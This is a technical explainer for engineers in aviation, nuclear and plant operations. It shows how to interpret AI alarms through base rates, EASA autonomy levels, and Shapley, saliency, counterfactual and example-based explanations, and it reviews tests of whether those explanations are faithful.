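# Explanations, Confidence Scores and Audit Trails for Engineers Who Use AI in Safety-Critical Operations

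## How engineers use AI outputs

Safety-critical operations are those in which a wrong decision can kill people or wreck equipment, such as flying aircraft, running nuclear or chemical plants, balancing power grids and signalling trains. People in these jobs have long relied on automatic alarms and controllers. Many now also work with artificial intelligence (AI), software that classifies sensor readings, predicts what a machine will do next, recommends actions or, in some installations, takes them itself. An output is whatever the system delivers in one case, and an engineer has to decide what to do about it. "Engineer" here includes control-room operators, pilots, air traffic controllers, inspectors and maintenance technicians.

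Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations in 2026, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One attraction is help with diagnosing alarms. Nuclear plants monitor thousands of components, and even on quiet days they get a stream of low-level alarms, most of them harmless. To tell a nuisance alarm from a failing machine, an engineer has to compare sensor trends with old work orders, condition reports and procedures, which are usually kept in separate systems. The software company Nuclearn (2026) sells Equipment AI, which gathers this material in one place and helps the engineer diagnose the alarm. It is in use at several nuclear plants. The company reports faster responses and diagnoses but gives no figures.

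The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the simple example of a cockpit system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot then confirms or corrects. More ambitious aids are coming. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpits, safety work and certification in Cologne in September 2026. For air traffic, EASA gives the example of a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, which helps to forecast their positions.

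AI can also control a network of equipment directly. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to control the heating and lighting of a university building. The stakes are lower than on a power grid, because interlocks and the slow response of a heated building limit the effects of most mistakes, but the physical problems are similar. Control strategies that looked promising in simulation did worse than the researchers expected in the real building, where people came and went irregularly and sensors covered only part of the space.

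### Three kinds of system

Predictive models take in measurements and return a class or a number, such as "bearing failing" or "40 days to failure". Large language models take in text and generate text, usually with some randomness built in, so the same question can get different answers. AI agents are programs that process data, choose among options and start actions on their own, often using a language model.

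The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The guidance includes a table showing where industry uses each kind of AI. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The table divides it into layers, from sensors at the bottom to office networks at the top. Sensors supply the data. Some local controllers run small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a machine in a known safe state. One layer up, models search control-room data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. Site-wide systems predict maintenance needs from stored plant data and offer recommendations. Language models and agents are mostly used in the office layers, where they work on exported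 data.

Atomic Canyon (2026), for example, opened NIVA, an AI assistant for office work, to the North American nuclear fleet in August. Plant staff ask it questions in plain language and get answers that cite the source records. A troubleshooting function, still in development at launch, would bring it closer to work on the equipment.

### Behaviour learned from data

Consider an invented plant with 1,000 pumps and a predictive model that flags pumps whose bearings are failing. Nobody wrote a rule for the model that says how much vibration is too much. Its developers collected past readings, labelled each one according to whether the bearing had turned out to be sound, and ran a learning algorithm over the collection. The algorithm compares the model's output with the label, measures the difference and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink it. After many rounds the developers freeze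 those numbers and install the model. (EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models frozen in this way, and leaves out any that go on learning in service.)

In conventional software development, engineers write requirements, programmers write code to meet them, and reviewers can trace the code back to the requirements. Aviation relies on this method so heavily that its safety assessors usually treat only hardware as liable to random failure and don't assign a numerical reliability to software.

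A learned model does not fit that arrangement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that such a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process, and that written requirements may not describe the behaviour fully. So the pump model can be wrong even when nothing has broken and its code runs as intended. It can also become less accurate without being modified. If the plant changes its production process, the readings may stop resembling the training data, and accuracy then falls gradually. CISA lists this effect, called drift, among the main risks of AI in industrial plants.

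### How much authority the system holds

Some AI systems only flag a problem on a screen and leave the response to the engineer, while others act themselves, such as by shutting down a pump. EASA classifies AI systems by this difference in authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its 2024 guidance sets out six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Engineer's authority | Example |
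|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, organises or predicts information | Full | A forecast added to a display |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the engineer's direction | Full | Setting up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to land |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions itself, and reshares tasks with the engineer as things change | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
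| 3A | Decides and acts; the engineer steps in on an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones whose operator can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no engineer involved | None | Any operation without a human supervisor |

By these definitions, the pump model is Level 1A if it only flags pumps. It would be Level 1B if it offered the engineer a choice between replacing the bearing now and waiting for the next planned shutdown, and Level 2 if it could stop the pump itself and the engineer could override it.

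The level reflects the most a system is designed to do, and it does not change when the system is doing less. If the level is in doubt, EASA wants developers to assume the higher one. EASA separately rates how serious a mistake would be, and its 2024 guidance initially allows no learned components in the two most critical classes of airborne equipment, whatever their level.

EASA has since added a Level 0 to the scale, for automation that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

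### Act, check or set aside

When the model raises an alarm about a pump bearing, the engineer can act on it, check it or set it aside. Acting on it means taking the pump out of service and replacing the bearing. Checking it means looking for evidence that does not come from the model, such as a vibration reading taken by hand, the pump's repair history or the opinion of a colleague who knows the machine. Setting it aside means logging the alarm and leaving the pump running.

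At Levels 1A and 1B all three options are open, because nothing happens until the engineer acts. At Level 2 the system may already be acting, and the engineer decides whether to intervene. At Level 3A the engineer can make that decision only when an alert arrives. Time also limits the options. A maintenance engineer may have days to check a bearing, while a pilot at decision height, the point on the approach for deciding whether to land or go around, has almost no time.

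How much qualification a tool needs also depends on whether engineers check its outputs. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if all its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. An engineer who stops checking therefore changes the safety case, perhaps without noticing.

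### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pumps have a failing bearing, and that a model catches 95% of failing bearings and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps. Only about 16% of its alarms would be real, but most people given these figures would guess that an alarm is very probably real.

On average, the model flags 9.5 of the 10 failing pumps and 49.5 (5%) of the 990 healthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
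|---|---|---|---|
| Failing bearing | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Healthy bearing | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

So the model raises about 59 alarms and 9.5 of them are real, or 16%. Five alarms in six are false. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(failing | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

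The 0.01 in that formula is the base rate, the share of all pumps that are failing, and it has the largest effect on the result. Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy pumps produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the failing ones. If 100 of the 1,000 pumps were failing, the same model would raise 140 alarms, and 95 of them, or 68%, would be real.

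The model is still useful because it narrows the search from 1,000 pumps to 59 and misses only one failing bearing in twenty. The absence of an alarm is more reliable than an alarm, since each of the 941 pumps without one has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of having a failing bearing.

The calculation does undermine the headline accuracy figure. The model gives the right output for 950 pumps out of 1,000, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 990 pumps, score 99% and miss every failing bearing. To decide what to do about an alarm, the engineer needs to know the chance that it is real and the costs of acting and not acting on it, which neither percentage provides. If a bearing failure in service costs more than about six times as much as a replacement, replacing the bearing on the alarm alone is worthwhile, even with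 a 16% chance that the alarm is real, assuming that the replacement prevents the failure. If a failure costs less than that, checking first is better, provided that the check is cheap and there is time for it.

### What else the engineer needs to know

The 16% is an average over all 59 alarms. Some will be almost certainly real and others nearly worthless, and sorting them takes information about each one. An explanation shows the engineer why the model flagged this pump and not the one beside it. Perhaps the bearing is running hot, or a sensor has worked loose. A confidence score is a number attached to the output that should indicate how likely the alarm is to be real. The engineer also needs to know whether the model can handle this pump at all. Developers design and test a system for a certain range and mix of conditions, called its operational design domain, and a pump of a new make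 or under an unusual load may fall outside it.

Two further kinds of information, audit trails and change logs, matter most after the event. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets somebody else reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and how people responded. CISA warns that a robust audit trail may be hard to produce for AI-driven decisions, even where regulations demand it. The change log is the part of the audit trail that records what the system altered, the old and new values, on whose authority it made the change and why. The log will be short for a model that only flags pumps, but the next shift needs it once a system can change a setpoint or stop a machine.

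EASA cautioned in a 2026 paper that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI outputs. One form of over-trust is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An engineer may replace a sound bearing because the model flagged it, even though the hand reading was normal, or walk past a noisy pump because no alarm sounded. CISA adds that people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to run the equipment without it. Under-trust can be just as harmful. Writing about building managers, Zech and colleagues observe that operators who do not trust a system switch it off, however well it performed in tests.

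Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. When some alarms are real and others false, no fixed policy achieves this, because the engineer has to judge each alarm. Replacing every flagged bearing requires opening about 50 healthy pumps, while ignoring every alarm leaves all 10 failing pumps running. An engineer who knew that 16% of alarms are real and acted on a random 16% of them would replace nine or ten bearings and find only one or two that were failing.

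## Explaining an output

An engineer trying to tell the pump model's real alarms from its false ones usually starts by asking why the model flagged a particular pump. An explanation is information about why a system gave one output rather than another.

### Explanation and its neighbours

Suppliers and regulators use several other terms for nearly the same thing, and the differences matter to anyone buying or approving a system. For EASA, explainability is a system's capability to give people understandable and relevant information on how it produces its results, and an explanation is that information in a particular case. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise explainability even if the control room screen shows no explanations.

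Transparency means access to the inside of a system, such as its code, training data and learned numbers. An engineer could hold a printout of every number in the pump model and still have no idea why it flagged one pump. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what the system does. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability as a quality that designers can build into the way a system reaches its decisions, and keeps "explanation" for the act of explaining a decision to somebody. (Miller also uses "explainability" as a synonym for interpretability, which does not quite match the regulator's vocabulary.)

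A justification gives good grounds for an output, whether or not those grounds helped produce it. If the manufacturer advises replacing bearings after ten years and the flagged pump is eleven years old, the pump's age is a sound reason to replace the bearing. But if the model has no input for age, the pump's age cannot be why the model raised the alarm.

EASA calls a description of a model's general behaviour a global explanation, and an account of a single output a local one. A global explanation might be that vibration influences the model's scores more than temperature does. This can be true in general but misleading about one case, because a pump with ordinary vibration and a very hot bearing may trigger an alarm almost entirely because of temperature. Local explanations can also be simpler, and so easier for people who are not AI specialists to understand.

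### Why this and not that

Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found that someone who asks why P happened nearly always means why P happened instead of Q, even if they don't mention Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil.

Whether an explanation answers someone's question depends on the foil, which is what they expected to happen instead. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Elmo drinks water because he is thirsty. That explanation satisfies someone who expected him to drink nothing, but someone who expected him to drink tea would want to know that he hates tea. In the same way, engineers can have different questions about the same pump alarm, depending on what they expected.

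| The engineer's question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why flag this pump, instead of leaving it off the list? | The readings that raised its score |
| Why this pump and not the one beside it? | The readings on which the two pumps differ |
| Why today and not last week? | The readings that have changed since |
| Why the bearing and not a misaligned coupling? | Something the model does not have |

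The model cannot help with the coupling because its developers trained it only to separate failing bearings from sound ones. Any explanation of its output will therefore compare those two conditions, even if the engineer at the pump suspects something else. When a classifier has many classes, somebody has to choose the foil (the class to compare the output with), and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls that choice non-trivial.

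Contrast also makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), another paper by Miller and colleagues, takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Someone answering a contrastive question needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, and can leave out most of the causes of each. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), one explains why P and not Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the other case. The foils people choose also tend to be close to the fact, so people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?" An engineer is likewise more likely to compare a flagged pump with another of the same make on the same duty than with the average of all 1,000.

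Some philosophers doubt that contrast is so fundamental to explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories can already deal with contrast, so the new theories are interesting but unnecessary. The dispute matters little in a pump room, because whichever theory is right, the engineer has some comparison in mind and needs an answer that addresses it.

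Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and their biases influence which. They also find causes more satisfying than statistics. If an engineer asks about an alarm and is told that 16% of alarms are real, the figure helps with the decision but doesn't explain the alarm. A designer who follows these findings will show only the one or two largest influences on the output, which suits the way people think but leaves the designer to decide what the engineer does not see.

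### Explanations for developers and for end users

EASA's 2024 guidance sorts explanations by audience. Developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings to find its limits, detect bias or reconstruct an accident. End users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, want enough detail to understand what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. A maintenance engineer who receives a pump alarm is an end user, but one who later analyses what the system did has an investigator's needs. The agency's 2026 proposal keeps this division, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the proposal's opening chapters.

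How much explanation the end user should get depends on the system's level of authority. At Level 1A, EASA sees no need for more than existing display design rules require, because the user's work hardly changes. From Level 1B upwards, the user needs explanations to use the outputs, except at Level 3B, where there is no user to receive them. A pump model that only flags pumps is Level 1A, so its developer would not have to give the engineer any further explanation. This seems too lenient for a list of 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Developers and investigators, however, need explanations at every level.

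The guidance sets numbered objectives for the developer. Under EXP-10, the developer should work out what need there is to explain each output that bears on the user's task. The next seven objectives cover five attributes of a good explanation.

| Attribute | Objective | What the developer should ensure | For a pump alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | EXP-11 | A clear, unambiguous form that makes sense within the task | "High vibration at the drive-end bearing", instead of a code for an input |
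| Relevance | EXP-12 | The user can judge from it whether the output is appropriate | The sensor and its reading, which the engineer can check by hand |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13, EXP-14 | Detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise and trust; the user can adjust it where the system allows | One line for the shift engineer, a full breakdown for a vibration specialist |
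| Timeliness | EXP-15, EXP-16 | The explanation comes when the user needs it and has time for it, with more on request | A short reason with the alarm, past readings on request |
| Validity | EXP-17 | The explanation is valid | Vibration really did drive the score |

EASA suggests, under relevance, that an explanation might contain the goal of the action, the conditions assumed in training, the steps or weights behind the result, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-off it made (such as between cost and risk) and the sources of its data. The last item comes from the cockpit, where two pilots may have weather information from different sources and need to agree on one. Most of the methods described below provide only the weights.

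Users don't read a long explanation in an emergency, but a very short one may not help them understand the output. EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail: the designer fixes a default, the user sets a preference in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits the designer has set.

The guidance on timing begins with training, before any output appears. What users learn then about how a system works helps them interpret its behaviour later, which EASA calls latent explainability. During operation, the system should announce an action beforehand if it will affect the rest of the job or might startle someone. For instance, a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should tell the crew first, because the change affects the aircraft's performance. Information with long-term consequences can come during the action. Afterwards, the system can explain on request,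 or unprompted to bring the user up to date. In a time-critical situation, a real-time explanation has no benefit and can wait. If the pump model had the authority to stop a pump, it should normally warn the operators who depend on the flow beforehand, but if a bearing were about to seize, it should stop the pump and explain later.

The guidance gives validity the least attention. It suggests ways to meet EXP-11 to EXP-16 but none for EXP-17, although an explanation can be clear, relevant and timely and still be invalid. Checking whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the model, requires separate tests.

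### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs ("features") to show how much each one moved it. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout.

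Suppose the model uses two inputs, vibration and temperature, and gives one pump a score of 0.81. To find out how much each reading contributed, an analyst also needs the scores the model would give without one or both readings. The score is 0.41 with vibration only, 0.11 with temperature only, and 0.01 with neither, which matches the share of pumps that are failing.

Vibration adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after temperature. Neither figure is more correct, so the Shapley method averages vibration's contribution over all possible orders of the inputs.

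| Order of arrival | Vibration adds | Temperature adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.41 − 0.01 = 0.40 | 0.81 − 0.41 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70 | 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

So vibration contributes 0.55 and temperature 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.81. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

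φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model has only that group's readings. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

The averages, 0.55 for vibration and 0.25 for temperature, do not show how much of the increase comes from the two inputs in combination. Vibration alone raises the score by 0.40 and temperature alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.80, which is 0.30 more than the sum of the two. That 0.30 arises because the pump is both shaking and hot, and the method gives half of it to each input.

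Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this way of explaining predictions under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that express an output as a sum of contributions, only one has a set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists three. Local accuracy means that the contributions add up to the output, as they do in the table. Missingness means that an absent input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if developers change the model so that an input has more effect, that input's contribution does not fall. LIME, an older method, does not guarantee that contributions add up to the output. It runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the case, fits a simple formula to the results, and reads each input's influence off the formula.

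The calculation needs the score "with temperature only", but the model also requires a number for vibration. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) treats the score as a conditional expectation, which is the average over the values the missing reading could plausibly take given the available readings. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs make 1,024 groups and thirty make more than a billion, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. SHAP's general-purpose version therefore approximates the result by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear.

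Neither assumption fits the pump. The extra 0.30 shows that the model is not linear, and a failing bearing tends to shake and heat up together. An approximation that treats vibration and temperature as independent will pair a hot bearing with the low vibration of a healthy pump. Such pumps rarely occur, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but they still go into the explanation. An analyst can avoid the approximation with two inputs, but a real monitoring system may have dozens.

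### What 0.55 does and does not mean

The attribution explains why the model gave this pump 0.81 when it gives the average pump 0.01, but the engineer may want to compare this pump with a different one. If the pump next door vibrates just as strongly and is not on the list, vibration cannot explain the difference between the two, which must come entirely from temperature. The attribution would mislead an engineer who wanted that comparison.

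Used with care, the attribution helps the engineer decide what to check first. Vibration contributed most to the score here, and a technician can measure it by hand in a few minutes. If the score had come mainly from temperature, it might have made more sense to check the lubrication or the load.

The attribution does not identify the cause of the fault. The high vibration reading helped to raise the score, but the vibration is itself an effect, probably of a worn bearing, although a bent shaft or a loose mounting could also produce it. A contribution of 0.55 does not show whether to replace the bearing, grease it or realign the shaft. The attribution also does not show whether the sensor is working properly, because the calculation takes every reading as given. Each of the 50 or so false alarms would come with an equally neat attribution, so having one is no evidence that the alarm is real.

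### Heat maps on images

When the input is a picture, such as an X-ray or thermal image of an aircraft part, each pixel is an input and a list of contributions would contain thousands of numbers. Developers therefore show the contributions as a heat map laid over the picture. The simplest kind, a saliency map, colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The integrated gradients method changes a blank image step by step into the real one and adds up the effect of each pixel along the way, so that the contributions again sum to the difference in score. Attention maps show how heavily the network weighted different parts of the input as it combined them.

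EASA lists saliency maps and local approximation, the approach LIME takes, among the methods for explaining single outputs of image-reading networks. It also lists methods for explaining the network as a whole, such as finding the images that most strongly activate a part of it. Developers can use these whole-network methods, but they are of little help to an inspector examining one X-ray.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not what the network responded to there. If the map highlights a bearing housing in a thermal image, the network may have responded to heat in the metal, a reflection or a painted label. An inspector who knows what a crack looks like will naturally take the highlighting to mean that the network found a crack, but that is the inspector's own inference.

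### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the pump, it might be "With vibration one third lower and everything else the same, there would have been no alarm." A program searches for the smallest such change by trying altered inputs on the model. An engineer needs no statistics to understand the explanation.

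Several different changes, such as less vibration or a cooler bearing, may each be enough to clear the alarm, and the program has to choose which to show. Some of the changes it finds may be physically impossible. Most importantly, a counterfactual describes the model and is not a repair instruction. Running the pump more slowly would lower the vibration reading and clear the alarm, but the bearing would keep failing.

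When a system chooses actions, the natural foil, or point of comparison, is an action it did not take. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK air traffic provider NATS and the University of Exeter, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to manage aircraft in a digital replica of the London Area Control Centre. The replica draws on data from more than 20 million flights. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents this agent as a case study in explainability. A controller supervising such an agent is more likely to ask why it turned an aircraft instead of climbing it than why it acted at all.

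Explaining an output by showing similar past cases suits maintenance work because technicians already reason that way. The program finds the few earlier pumps most similar to the flagged one and shows what happened to them: "Four of the five most similar pumps had a failing bearing." The engineer can then pull the work orders. Which pumps count as similar depends on what the program compares. If it compares raw readings, it finds pumps in a similar condition, which is good evidence about the flagged pump but may have little to do with how the model reached its score. If it compares the model's internal representations, it finds pumps that the model treats alike, some of which may look nothing like the flagged pump to a mechanic.

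### Readable models and written reasons

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A two-line rule that flags any pump whose vibration and bearing temperature both exceed set limits needs no separate explanation, so there is no risk of an explanation that misreports how it works. Short decision trees and scorecards can also be read directly, but a tree with several hundred branches is too large to follow in practice. EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some developers back towards AI that reasons from explicit logic and knowledge. Whether safety-critical work should use only readable models is disputed. Even a readable rule may have badly chosen limits.

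Language models can also state their reasons in words, either as a series of steps before the answer or afterwards, when the user asks. In both cases the model generates the reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, by predicting likely words, and nothing in that process forces them to match the computation that led to the answer. The main advantage is that the engineer can choose the foil by asking a follow-up question, such as why the fault is not a misaligned coupling, whereas every other method here has its foil built in.

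Fluent text makes it easy to confuse a justification with an explanation. "The vibration pattern is typical of bearing wear" may be true of pumps and a good reason to open this one, but not the reason the model flagged it. If the rationale cites a work order, as the nuclear industry's office assistants do in theirs, the engineer can at least look it up and judge what it shows about the pump, without having to decide whether the model used it.

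### An application in car design

In *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026), Son, Sugiura and colleagues at Siemens Digital Industries Software apply these methods to car bodies. Every structure has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily, and at each one it deforms in a particular pattern called a mode shape. The whole body may twist or bend, or a single panel may vibrate. Specialists usually sort these patterns by eye from computer simulations and have to repeat the work for each new variant of the car. The Siemens model sorts them automatically.

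The simulations divide the body into a fine mesh, and a design engineer would learn little from a map of influence over thousands of mesh points. Son and colleagues instead represent the body shell as a network whose nodes are regions that engineers already use in their reviews. Links join regions that touch or pass loads to each other. The model updates its description of each region with information from its neighbours, combines all the regions into one description of the body and assigns a class such as torsion or bending. An explanation can then show which regions led to the result.

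The explanation was useful here largely because of the choice of inputs. A method such as saliency can only attribute an output to the inputs that the model receives, and Son and colleagues complain that the usual techniques often have no connection to engineering terms. For the pump, no technician can use an attribution to raw vibration data, sampled thousands of times a second, but an attribution to "vibration at the drive-end bearing" can be put in a sentence. Regions also stay the same when the mesh changes, which makes the model easier to reuse on the next car.

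This is design work, where a specialist can look at the same mode shape and disagree without time pressure. Operators in a control room have less time and often less opportunity to see the answer for themselves. The Siemens team also suggests combining explanations with uncertainty estimates to decide which simulations to run next, but describes this as an extension it has not fully validated.

### A broken sensor and an irrelevant reason

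Suppose the vibration sensor on the flagged pump has worked loose and rattles against the housing, while the bearing is in good condition. The model receives the same readings as before, so it gives the same score, 0.81, with the same contributions of 0.55 and 0.25. The explanation is correct because the vibration reading did drive the score, but the alarm is false.

The explanation is still useful because it directs the engineer to the vibration reading, and a measurement by hand then shows that the sensor is faulty. The engineer needs the model to score the pump again without the bad reading. With temperature only, the score is 0.11. Subtracting vibration's share from the original score (0.81 − 0.55) gives 0.26, which is too high because most of temperature's 0.25 came from its combination with the faulty vibration reading. Contributions describe how a particular score came about, so the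 engineer can't remove one and keep the others.

In the other case, the model has a third input, the type of data logger on each pump. Technicians at this plant fit a portable logger to any pump that sounds wrong, so pumps with portable loggers failed far more often than the rest in the training data. The model learned this association and now flags a pump with a portable logger, and the attribution assigns most of the score to the logger. The technician opens the pump and finds a failing bearing.

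This alarm would count as a success in a tally of correct alarms, but it adds almost nothing to what the plant already knew. The logger has no effect on the bearing and is there because the technician already suspected a problem. An engineer who treats the suspicion and the alarm as two separate signs is counting the same evidence twice. The model will also tend to miss failing pumps that nobody has suspected yet, which are the ones the plant bought it to find.

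A justification would have concealed the problem, because a supplier or a language model asked for good grounds could have pointed to the high vibration, and everyone would have agreed. Only an explanation in the strict sense would have revealed that the score came from the logger. The engineer should replace this bearing, because the evidence in the opened pump is conclusive, and then report the alarm to the developers even though it was correct. EASA wants developers to use explanations to detect leftover bias and to confirm that a system has no unintended behaviour, but the first person to notice that a score came from a logger may well be the engineer doing the repair.

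## Checking an explanation against the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. The attribution that gave most of a pump's score to its portable logger was faithful but sounded odd. A sentence about high vibration would have sounded right but given the wrong reason for the score.

Engineers can judge from experience whether an explanation is plausible, but experience with bearings does not show them how a trained model uses its inputs. Someone has to test the explanation on the model itself. Even if the explanation passes, the alarm may still be false.

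### Changing the inputs

The most direct test is to change an input that the explanation ranks as important and see whether the output changes. In the explanation for the flagged pump, vibration has a contribution of 0.55 and temperature 0.25. Removing the vibration reading lowers the score by 0.70, and removing the temperature reading lowers it by 0.40. Vibration has both the larger contribution and the larger effect, so the explanation passes this test.

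The drops do not equal the contributions, and a tester who required them to would reject a correct explanation. The two drops add up to 1.10, more than the 0.80 divided between the two readings, because each removal also destroys the 0.30 that the readings produce only in combination. An exact Shapley calculation on two inputs always gets the order right, so the test is more useful for a monitoring system with dozens of inputs, where the supplier has to approximate. The test should also cover inputs that the explanation ranks low. If changing the logger type moves the score a lot but the explanation gave the logger no contribution, the explanation has missed an input that affects the score.

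Replacing a removed reading with another number can produce a set of readings that is unrealistic for a pump. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Hooker and colleagues, called Remove and Retrain, that avoids this. The tester deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, retrains the model without them and measures how much worse it performs. But this tests a different model from the one that was explained. A pump model retrained without vibration might rely on temperature, which tends to rise with vibration, and perform almost as well. The tester would then wrongly conclude that vibration had not mattered to the original model.

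These tests are indirect because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. A developer can avoid this problem by building a model whose basis is known in advance. For example, they could train a pump model on the logger type alone, run the explanation method on it and check whether the method ranks the logger type first. If the method fails this test, engineers should not trust it on a model whose basis is unknown.

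### Changing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the input the same and damaged the model. They reasoned that a heat map explaining what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. In one test, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned remained, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new pictures, so its heat maps should have looked quite different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

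Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Simple gradients, the basis of the plain saliency map, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of pixels by signed contribution lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the researchers randomised the network's top layers. Yet a person could still make out the bird from the test picture in the heat map after they had randomised several blocks. The method multiplies the network's sensitivity at each pixel by the pixel's own value, so the picture shows through whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any learning, whose output looked strikingly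 like some of the heat maps. An inspector who sees the outline of a bearing housing light up cannot tell by eye whether the outline comes from the network or from the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the verdict on individual methods. It used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the randomisation test. The test's result therefore depends on the pictures and the task, so a pass on a public photo collection is weak evidence that a method would pass on thermal images of pumps.

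Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the learned numbers, and they could still misrepresent what those numbers do.

### Comparing several methods

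An analyst without access to the learned numbers can run two or three explanation methods on the same case and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they put different inputs at the top of the list, put the same inputs in a different order, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score. All but one thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves. For the pump's vibration, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.55 are all correct, but each measures something different about the same model.

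Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets.

- On COMPAS, a set of US court records with seven inputs for each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several defendants.
- On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.
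- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. At the level of single pixels, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.001.

Some measures overstate how well explanation methods agree, such as the share of inputs that two top-five lists have in common. With only seven inputs, any two such lists must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6 even if the explanations are unrelated. A supplier who reports "80% agreement" should also report how much agreement chance would produce.

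In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An engineer with two conflicting explanations of a pump alarm has the same problem, but can also measure the pump.

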